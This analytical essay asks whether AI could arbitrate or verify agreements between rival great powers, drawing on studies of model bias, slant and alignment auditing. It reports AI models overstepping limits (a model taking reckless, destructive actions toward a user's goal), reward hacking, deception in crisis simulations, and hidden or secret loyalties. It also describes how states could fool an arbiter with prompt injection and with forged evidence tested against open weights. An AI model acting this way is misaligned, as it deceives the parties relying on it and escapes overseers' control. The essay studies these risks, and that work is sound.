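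An award's legitimacy can still be disputed when a human arbitrator uses AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* covers an American case in which the losing party accused a human arbitrator of having ChatGPT decide the dispute. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation. States already reject awards from human tribunals, and the use of AI would give them another reason to do so.

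Researchers can test how AI models behave as judges by giving a model the same case hundreds of times. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. Sympathy had swayed the human judges a little.

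The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, on deciding which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges. He pointed out that law students are also rigid about rules, and that few people would want them on the bench.

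Rival states, however, might prefer a judge who sticks to the text, because its rulings are easier to predict. A government deciding whether to give up its right to reject rulings would value that predictability. But rigidity is least helpful in cases the text doesn't cover, such as when one state trains a model to just under the limit and then improves it for months. Posner also warned that the reasons an AI model gives may not be what drove its decision. A government could therefore demand written reasons, accept the risk that they would reveal secrets, and still get a persuasive opinion that did not explain the ruling.

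AI judges have biases. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, changed the order in which models read the evidence in simplified criminal cases. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgements of guilt and had less effect on those of the newer GPT-5.2, but carefully written prompts did not reliably remove the effect from either model. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced models less than it influences people, but that models had a stronger tendency than people to judge somebody more favourably for having been wronged. In most international disputes both sides say they are the victim, and a model with this tendency would favour the side that made its claim more convincingly.

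The largest of these studies is Wu (2026), *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, which collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors. Emotional appeals by the defendant could backfire, as they sometimes do with human juries. The political outlook that Wu assigned to each simulated juror strongly affected how severe its verdict was. So whoever writes an arbiter's instructions can shift its rulings, which is one more reason to fix the prompt in the agreement. (A model may also have picked up a national slant in training, before anyone writes it a prompt.)

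An AI arbiter could be biased and still be an improvement on human judges in some respects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists evidence that judges favour their own group, let irrelevant numbers influence them and treat events as more predictable once they know the outcome. Asylum judges differ enormously in how they decide, even when courts assign cases at random. But if three human arbitrators have different prejudices, those prejudices will partly cancel out, whereas three copies of one model will tend to share the same bias, and a state that discovers it can exploit it in every case.

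### Filling gaps in an agreement

Interpreting an unclear agreement is the part of ruling that ordinary code cannot do, and lawyers disagree about whether AI can. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. One of their objections is that no experiment can establish whether a model has read a contract correctly, because there are no known correct readings to compare its answers with.

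In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real, signed contracts and hid a term the parties had negotiated, usually one about what should happen if some event occurred. They then described such an event and asked people and AI models to predict the missing term from the rest of the contract. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%. When the researchers rewrote other parts of a contract to favour one side, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, so the models were not relying only on what contracts normally contain.

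The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. They still beat every group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. A first treaty limiting AI training would have few precedents on which to base such expectations, so an arbiter's accuracy would probably be closer to 60%.

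Diplomats also leave some gaps in treaties on purpose, because they could not agree on a point but still wanted to sign. Arbel and Hoffman exclude deliberate disagreement from their claims, since the parties had no shared intention for an interpreter to recover. An arbiter that filled such a gap would be making new law for two great powers, and one of them would presumably object.

Arbel and Hoffman think their method could work for treaties. It would be a good test of an AI arbiter if the treaties were new or unpublished, since models may have been trained on published ones. The two governments could each draft practice agreements, hide some of the terms from the model, and see how often it recovered what the drafters had meant.

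### Finding facts

Fact-finding requires less trust from the two states than mediation or binding rulings, but it may be the hardest of the three to build. Forethought lists its six technologies roughly from most to least achievable and puts confidential monitoring last, after negotiation and arbitration.

In Forethought's sketch, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor reads all the data of the organisation under inspection and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions, and deletes the data. Forethought thinks AI can already compare an institution's public claims with its internal records reasonably well, and suggests trying this on old cases where investigators know what the files contain, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company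 Enron. For confidential monitoring, it proposes starting by building prototypes and working with auditing firms, so the field is at an early stage.

Much of the difficulty comes from how accurate the arbiter must be. Suppose it rules once a day on two states that are both keeping to the limit, and 99% of its rulings are correct. It will make three or four false accusations a year. Reducing that to one in about 27 years would require 99.99% accuracy.

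In an ordinary audit, a person looks into each alarm before anyone acts on it. Forethought relies on this check in the simpler version of its oversight tool, where AI reads everything and people review the most important irregularities. A sealed arbiter lacks that safeguard if no human may see the records. The states could restore some of it by having a second, differently built model examine every alarm, or by letting an accusation justify only a human inspection of one site.

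Physical facts are even harder to establish. Forethought writes that current systems cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. If one state's power bills suggest that a data centre was running at full capacity but its logs suggest that it was idle, the arbiter has to decide which is accurate without visiting the building.

### From small disputes to great powers

The systems that work today rely on other institutions to correct their mistakes. If the construction tool drafts a bad award, a human arbitrator can correct it, and a court can set it aside. The losses are financial, and a firm that uses arbitration often can expect mistakes in its favour to balance some of those against it. But a state that loses a ruling on a military programme may not get another case that matters as much.

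Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of an arbitrator's work, including gathering evidence, weighing different viewpoints and writing up a decision. But it doubts that their judgement is good enough for high-stakes disputes, and it thinks fully verifiable neutrality is not yet possible. It proposes, among other things, running an AI arbitrator alongside a normal arbitration, with the same evidence but no power over the result. States could try this with fishing or tariff disputes long before they trusted the system with military ones.

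Researchers have put AI models into simulated international crises, but mostly as national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They tried to deceive each other, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. A model told to be a neutral arbiter might behave quite differently, so these experiments are weak evidence about arbiters. They are more relevant to how the rival states would behave, since governments will have AI advisers too, and those advisers may be good at deception.

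### Evidence made to mislead

Every accuracy figure so far comes from material that nobody designed to fool the model being tested. But a state that has broken an agreement will submit the set of records most likely to pass.

If the arbiter's weights are open, a state that wants to hide a violation can first test its records on its own copy. Suppose the arbiter catches 99% of violations in testing and misses the other 1% because of incidental details of layout or wording. If the state tried 1,000 versions of the incriminating records, about ten would pass. It could then submit one of those, and the arbiter would miss the violation despite its 99% accuracy. The states should therefore measure how much effort it takes to fool the arbiter, which they could do by giving each side's best experts several months and a large budget to try.

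Such experts might begin with tactics suggested by the experiments on AI judges, such as varying the order of the evidence, as Bessis and colleagues did, or presenting their country as the injured party. They could also hide instructions to the model inside a document. Forethought names this trick, called prompt injection, as a danger even for AI that helps ordinary groups reach decisions. Some attempts would backfire, as the emotional appeals did in Wu's study, but a state that could practise would drop those before the real case.

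A more intelligent arbiter would resist many of these tricks. It might notice that a data centre's logs were inconsistent with its cooling bills, or that forty engineers had described an event in the same words. But the state preparing the records would also have more intelligent AI, and could use it to remove the inconsistencies first. Forethought expects checking claims to be substantially harder when an institution manipulates its own data, perhaps with AI, than when it is honest.

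Even a highly intelligent arbiter also cannot extract information that is not in the evidence. If a state trains a forbidden model in a secret facility that appears in none of its files, its submission may be identical to that of a state with no such facility, and the arbiter must then give both the same answer. Only outside evidence, such as satellite images, a defector's testimony, or readings from devices the state does not control, can distinguish the two cases.

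In Forethought's arbitration design, a party that submits evidence the system judges very likely to be fraudulent receives a small additional sanction. This should discourage clumsy forgery, but it does less to deter a state that expects to get away with it. Wrongly accusing a great power of fraud would also start a new dispute.

### A limit on every mediator

Suppose that nobody forges anything and that the mediator never makes a mistake. It still needs to find out how much each side would accept, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this usually has a price. They considered a seller who owns something and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only what the thing is worth to itself, and neither can be sure that a mutually beneficial deal exists. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem states that no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

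- the two trade whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does;
- neither can gain by misstating its value;
- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to contribute money.

Between states, the "seller" might be a government that could close a missile base, and the "buyer" a rival that would offer trade concessions in return. The theorem covers every possible procedure, including one run by an AI far more intelligent than either government, because the parties would still have a reason to mislead it.

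The standard example shows the size of the loss. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the difference is *d* = *v* − *c*. If the two traded whenever *d* was above zero, they would gain 1/6 on average, counting cases where no deal was possible as zero.

A keen buyer, however, can pretend to be lukewarm to get a lower price, so the procedure has to leave an honest buyer at least as much profit as pretending would bring. The same goes for the seller. Averaged over all cases, these profits come to 1 − *d* for each completed deal, while the deal creates only *d*. The procedure can therefore cover these profits only if *d* averages at least 1/2 in the deals that go through, but *d* averages just 1/3 when every beneficial deal goes through.

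The best remedy is to turn away the small deals. If the parties trade only when *d* is at least some threshold *t*, the average rises to (1 + 2*t*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *t* = 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

which is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, but there are many of them: 44% of all the deals that would have benefited both sides.

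One procedure that does this well has each party submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two. A buyer whose true value is 0.8 does best by bidding about 0.62, and a seller whose true value is 0.6 does best by asking for 0.65. The deal then fails, although both would have gained from trading at 0.7.

Losing 16% of the gains is tolerable in a market but more serious if a failed deal means an arms race. However, the theorem is less of an obstacle when failure would be terrible for everyone. In the earlier example, one state would concede no more than 60 of a prize worth 100, and its rival would accept no less than 70. If each side stood to lose 30 from war instead of 10, the first state would concede up to 80 and the second would accept as little as 50. A mediator could then propose 65 without asking either state to reveal its secret. Two nuclear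 powers may often be in this position when the alternative is war, though less often when the alternative is only a continued arms race.

Repeated dealings also weaken the limit, because the mediator may discount next year's claims from a state that exaggerates today. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed that settling many issues together helps for a related reason. If two states have a hundred similar issues to settle, the mediator can let each call only 25 vital, and each then does best by naming the ones it cares about most. With enough separate issues, nearly all the loss disappears. Great powers have fewer disputes than this, however, and their disputes differ from one another. A government might also ruin its reputation with the mediator to win the one dispute that decides the balance of power.

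Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do better by misleading a mediator. It hopes for a design in which this seldom helps them, or in which they cannot easily tell when it would. The second hope looks fragile if each government has an AI adviser that can work out when misleading the mediator would help.

Checking the parties' claims against evidence would be a more direct way around the proof, which assumes that only the buyer knows the buyer's value. If a state let the arbiter read its cabinet minutes and war plans inside a sealed machine, the arbiter could estimate how much the state would concede without relying on the state's own claims. But a government that expected this inspection could keep a second, false set of minutes for the arbiter to read.

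## What follows from one side's companies building it

American companies lead in AI and Chinese companies are some months behind, so the first system capable of arbitrating between the two countries will probably be American. The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make the best open-weight models.

Estimates of the gap range from four to ten months. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In April, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released the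 previous December.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored at least 95% on every public test of advanced school mathematics, matching the best American models. It scored 42% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

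CAISI also tested the models against prompt injection. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. However, CAISI belongs to one of the two rival states, and Z.ai rates its own model higher than CAISI does. Z.ai places GLM-5.2's coding between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. CAISI measured it well below an older version, using a test that CAISI wrote itself.

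Most of these comparisons leave out models that laboratories have not released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and Chinese developers take another six months to match it, the real gap is nine months. The gap can close faster in some fields. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. If the gap stays roughly the same, a Chinese system of similar ability would probably follow the first American arbiter within about a year.

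A model's origin could affect its rulings in three ways. The model may reflect a national outlook from its training data or its company's policies. The company's home government may press the company to alter the model or reveal the material given to it. And whoever controls access and updates could withdraw or change the model once both states depend on it.

### Measuring national slant

Researchers have mostly studied the outlook that models absorb. Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked popular models to describe a large number of political figures in the six official UN languages, then assessed how favourably each description portrayed its subject. Models from different regions judged the same people differently, and a single model's judgments changed with the language of the prompt. American models also differed from each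 other on progressive values, and Chinese models differed according to whether their makers were aiming at international or domestic users.

A model's answer about a territorial dispute can also depend on the language of the question. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024) asked models who owned each of 251 disputed territories, in each claimant's language. A model could give the Spratly Islands to one country when asked in Chinese and to another when asked in Vietnamese or Tagalog. Two governments that each tested the arbiter in their own language might both conclude that it supported their claims.

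The developer's country has its own effect on a model's answers. Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from inside and outside China 145 questions about Chinese politics, and the Chinese models refused to answer more often and made more errors. They still held back more than foreign models when asked in English, where censored Chinese text should have less influence. This suggests that companies' deliberate choices matter as well as the training data. Governments influence those choices. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

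Official American tests have found a similar slant. A 2025 evaluation by CAISI listed censorship among the risks of DeepSeek's models. They repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official writes that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more closely aligned with Party narratives, in English as well as Mandarin. However, a test built around Chinese narratives doesn't measure how much American models repeat American ones. A Chinese agency could presumably write a test on which GPT-5.5 did worse than DeepSeek.

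So a model's slant depends on both the developer's country and the language of the prompt. The language effect is much easier to remove, because the arbiter can read each case in both languages and flag any ruling that differs between them. The developer's influence would remain in both versions.

### Slant in foreign policy decisions

A test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI is closer to ruling on treaties than questions about politicians are. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and asked them to recommend what a state should do. The researchers put different countries into the same situations. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi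 Must Address* puts the total at 66,473 data points.

China's Qwen2 gave some of the most escalatory advice, but so did two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and one of Meta's Llama models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also American, were more restrained. The later version of Jensen and colleagues' benchmark added DeepSeek V3, and CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found hawkish tendencies in DeepSeek and in other popular models.

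The models did treat countries differently, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain in the same situation. American and Chinese models shared this tendency, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text, so a panel of one American and one Chinese arbiter would not cancel it out. The experiment tested 2024 models advising one side, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would rule between two. But its method of swapping the countries would work well for testing an arbiter.

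Suppose the arbiter hears 100 disputes, of which 80 are clear and split evenly. A fair arbiter would also split the other 20 evenly, but this one leans towards the United States and gives it 15. The United States wins 55 to 45, which might just mean that it had the better cases. Before signing, the two governments could write 1,000 close disputes and run each one twice, with the countries swapped the second time. A fair model would favour the same argument whichever country made it. The slanted model, if its lean was about as strong in every close case, would rule for the United States both times in about 500 of the pairs.

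Once they found the slant, they could retrain the model or replace the countries' names with "State A" and "State B". But in data-centre records, the make of the chips or the language of the engineers' notes could often still identify the countries to the model. Slant should matter less in fact-finding than in interpreting an agreement.

A model's training can affect its work in unexpected areas, and examiners who only ask it about subjects such as Taiwan or Tiananmen would miss these effects. Just Security's essay cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote computer code. Serious security flaws were up to 50% more likely when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

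### Pressure from the home government

A model that is fair when the two states sign an agreement to use it could become unfair later if its builder's government intervenes. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. American law can compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages and forbid them to say so. It is less clear whether Washington could force an AI company to alter a model. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled the question. A government could also act without using the law, by planting an employee in the company or asking its managers for a favour.

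Both governments already treat this kind of exposure as a reason to reject foreign software. Just Security's essay recounts that the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The department considered that risk unacceptable however well the software worked. By that reasoning, Washington would reject an arbiter for being Chinese even if it passed every test of fairness.

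In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and made the order public in October. According to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), the notice cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. Running a downloaded copy on American computers would remove much of that risk, but the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. An arbiter built on DeepSeek's weights would seem to fall under the order wherever it ran.

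China's commerce ministry called the American restrictions discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. China keeps foreign models out too. Its 2023 rules let regulators block foreign services offered to the Chinese public if they break the rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. Chinese companies have added their own restrictions. Alibaba, for example, barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

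These measures cover everyday use in offices and by the public, and governments sometimes make exceptions for an agreement they want. But an American or Chinese leader who proposed the other country's system as arbiter would be asking officials to trust it with military secrets when they do not allow that kind of system on an office computer.

### Who can switch it off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US government to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a method of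 getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, although it disagreed that the method justified a recall.

The government lifted the controls after about three weeks. DW reports that Anthropic first had to agree to conditions, including a commitment to detect and address security problems. Announcing the decision, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

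If Beijing had been relying on Fable 5 to settle a dispute that June, it would have lost access to the arbiter in one evening, for reasons unrelated to the dispute. A government that can cut off access in this way can also do it deliberately, for example the day before a ruling it expects to lose.

China is preparing similar controls. A draft published in October would let Beijing restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. An arbiter built to read records from military data centres might well count as such an agent. The draft exempts access over the internet to a model that stays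 on the company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is the worst form of access for a rival, which would have to send its secrets to China and could not inspect the weights.

The two states could protect themselves by keeping a copy of the weights in a sealed machine that neither controls, and agreeing to change it only if both sign. Nobody could then switch the arbiter off by ending a subscription. But the copy would stay the same while each government's own AI improved, and within a year or two those systems might find ways to fool it. The states would then need an update, probably from the same company, and they would have to trust that company and its government again with every new version.

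### Crypto AG

A state that does not trust its rival's supplier might look for a neutral one. For most of the Cold War, governments could buy machines to encrypt their messages from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. More than 120 countries did so over the years, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan.

In 2020 Greg Miller of the Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, used a classified CIA history to reveal that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. American codebreakers helped design its machines so that they could read the customers' messages. Most of the staff did not know this, including a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

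Customers examined the machines, so the designers wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would not detect and that would look like honest mistakes if found. After the Falklands War, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. The company sent an expert who blamed an older device and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. The supplier of an AI arbiter could likewise call one bad ruling an ordinary error, and with a large AI model that explanation would be quite believable.

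In 1978 President Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David to negotiate peace. Egypt used Crypto AG's encryption machines, and American intelligence was reading President Sadat's messages to Cairo during the talks. The mediator therefore had private information that one party had not agreed to share. The talks still succeeded and the peace has lasted, so a compromised channel does not always ruin an agreement, but Egypt had no chance to decide whether it could accept that risk.

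Switzerland's neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later benefited from the arrangement. The Soviet Union and China, the two biggest targets, never bought the machines because they suspected the company's ties to the West. The company more easily deceived states that had fewer means of checking it. A great power negotiating over an AI arbiter would be more like the Soviet Union than Argentina, and Crypto AG's history would give it another reason for suspicion.

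### An arbiter from a third country

Despite this history, the two states could still use an AI from a country that neither considers an enemy, such as Switzerland or Singapore. Unlike Crypto AG's customers, they could demand the weights, training data and code. Swiss public universities made all three public for a model called Apertus, released in 2025. A hidden owner would find it much harder to tamper with a system built this openly.

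But such a model would be less capable. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but Kimi K3 also had more money and computing power behind it, and the United States and China have most of both. A system built on the scale of Apertus might be good enough only for checking records.

A third country's model may also be less independent than it looks. It would almost certainly run on chips designed by American companies, or possibly Chinese ones. To save money, its developers might start from another developer's open weights, or they might train it on the answers of a stronger foreign model. In either case, it could pick up some of the original model's slant. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can download a Chinese model, adapt it and rename it without disclosing where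 it came from. The rivals would therefore need to check the supplier's training records as well as its nationality.

If a small country built the system, its government would also be under pressure from both sides. Washington or Beijing could threaten the country's trade or recruit a few of its engineers, and a favourable ruling might be worth far more to them than the effort. A jointly owned laboratory would have its own difficulties, but each rival could at least watch the other's engineers.

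### The case for using a rival's technology

Great powers have often depended on equipment made by their rivals. For more than two decades, the United States launched military satellites on Atlas rockets with Russian RD-180 engines. The engines were good, and American engineers could test them. The United States kept using them for ten years after Russia seized Crimea, while it developed a replacement. China ran much of its government on Microsoft Windows, and in 2003 Microsoft agreed to let Chinese officials inspect the source code. In both cases, building a substitute as good would have taken years.

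American companies are making a similar choice about AI. The House Homeland Security Committee found that they already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best American ones. The committee considers this a mistake, and compares it with the purchases of Huawei equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. But the companies' behaviour shows that many careful buyers will accept a rival's AI if they can run it on their own computers.

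Britain tried the most thorough version of testing. From 2010, security-cleared engineers at a centre in Banbury examined Huawei's equipment for British networks. Huawei paid the engineers, and government officials supervised their work. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws, which the British authorities attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. The engineers also struggled to confirm that the software running in the networks matched the source code they had inspected. The arrangement lasted ten years despite many critical reports. It ended in 2020, when Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after new American sanctions cut the company off from trusted chip suppliers. The sanctions meant that Huawei's equipment would change in ways the centre could not easily check.

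These examples are encouraging for the less demanding jobs. A fault in a rocket engine usually becomes obvious, and a state can check some of a fact-finder's answers against its own intelligence. States may never discover a biased interpretation of an agreement in these ways. Detecting a secret loyalty is also harder than measuring slant.

A state may also benefit from accepting a somewhat biased mediator if it keeps the right to refuse proposals. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, the weaker state expected only 10 from a war. If the mediator always proposed giving 88 to the stronger state, the weaker one would still get 12. It would have good reason to resent the mediator, but it would do better by accepting than by fighting. This argument does not extend to binding rulings or enforcement, where a biased arbiter could leave a state worse off than if there were no agreement.

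Open weights also make slant easier to correct. The House committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and the same kind of retraining can remove political censorship. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a 70-billion-parameter version of this model did resist censorship, but that some of the refusals came back in a copy compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Two states that corrected an arbiter's slant would therefore have to repeat their tests on the exact version that went into the sealed machine.

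## Whether anyone can check where the system's loyalty lies

Two governments can measure an AI arbiter's national slant by swapping the countries in mock disputes, because a slant affects ordinary cases. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person, company or state while appearing to serve everyone. It is harder to find, because an arbiter that has one might rule fairly in every mock dispute.

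*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about how a few people might use AI to seize power in their own country. One danger it describes is that the head of an AI company could make one generation of AI systems secretly loyal, and that those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Very few people would have to know. AI systems already help build new ones. According to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research code and help assess whether new models are aligned. An arbiter built with the help of earlier AI systems could inherit a loyalty that none of its engineers knew about.

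An arbiter can also go wrong without anyone planning it. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a model may learn a goal that produces high scores but differs from what its developers wanted. Suppose they reward an arbiter for rulings that both governments accept. It might learn to keep both governments content, and so clear whichever state had cheated, because an accusation would end the agreement.

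The builder has as much reason as its rival to find an accidental goal like this, so the rival can give some weight to the builder's tests for one. The rival should give very little weight to the builder's assurance that nobody planted a loyalty in the system.

Even a developer that looks hard for problems can miss them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. The company first gave the model to a limited number of its own staff, and it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added more monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

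### What an audit can draw on

Behavioural tests are the easiest part of an alignment audit to run. The auditors, or an AI agent working for them, give the model mock disputes to settle and look for unfair rulings. If they find none in 3,000 mock disputes, they can be about 95% confident that the model rules unfairly in fewer than one in 1,000 disputes of that kind. They learn much less about other kinds of dispute, and a real crisis might not resemble any of the mock disputes.

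Training records can reveal a fault that the model has never shown in a test. An auditor who searches them may find material that taught the model to favour one country, or a scoring rule that rewarded the wrong thing. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the records are complete. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest re-running parts of the training and checking that the result matches the weights in use. The two states would have to do this in a data centre that both trust with the builder's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

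Auditors who have the weights can also study a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits these patterns into features that people can often label, such as "criticism of government". Another, the activation oracle, is a second AI model trained to describe the patterns in words. Auditors can also change a pattern and see how the model's answers change. These methods may show what a model registers but leaves out of its answers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that it was crossing a line.

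### How often audits succeed

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports the experiment that most later ones build on. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated scoring system used in training would rate highly, whether or not this helped the user. For instance, it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who knew only that something was wrong with the model then had three days to find out what. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

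Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result is a good reason to give a rival more than chat access. The experiment also took a lot of experts' time, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. Researchers have since handed much of the auditing to AI agents. According to the announcement of Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

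Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained each version not to admit to it. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then questioned each model, used whatever tool the researchers had given it, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right.

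The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only a chat window and 58% of the time with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group of models, the agent's average success rate across all the tools was 22%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Experiments like this have established that hidden behaviour can go undetected by checks designed to find it.

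The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added through brief extra training may be easier to detect than one that developed gradually. They also tested the agent only on models with a planted behaviour, so their results don't show how often it would report one that wasn't there.

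One of the behaviours tested fairly closely resembles that of a disloyal arbiter. The model praised the work of anyone who said they were a researcher at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model, and none of the tools for reading the model's internals helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

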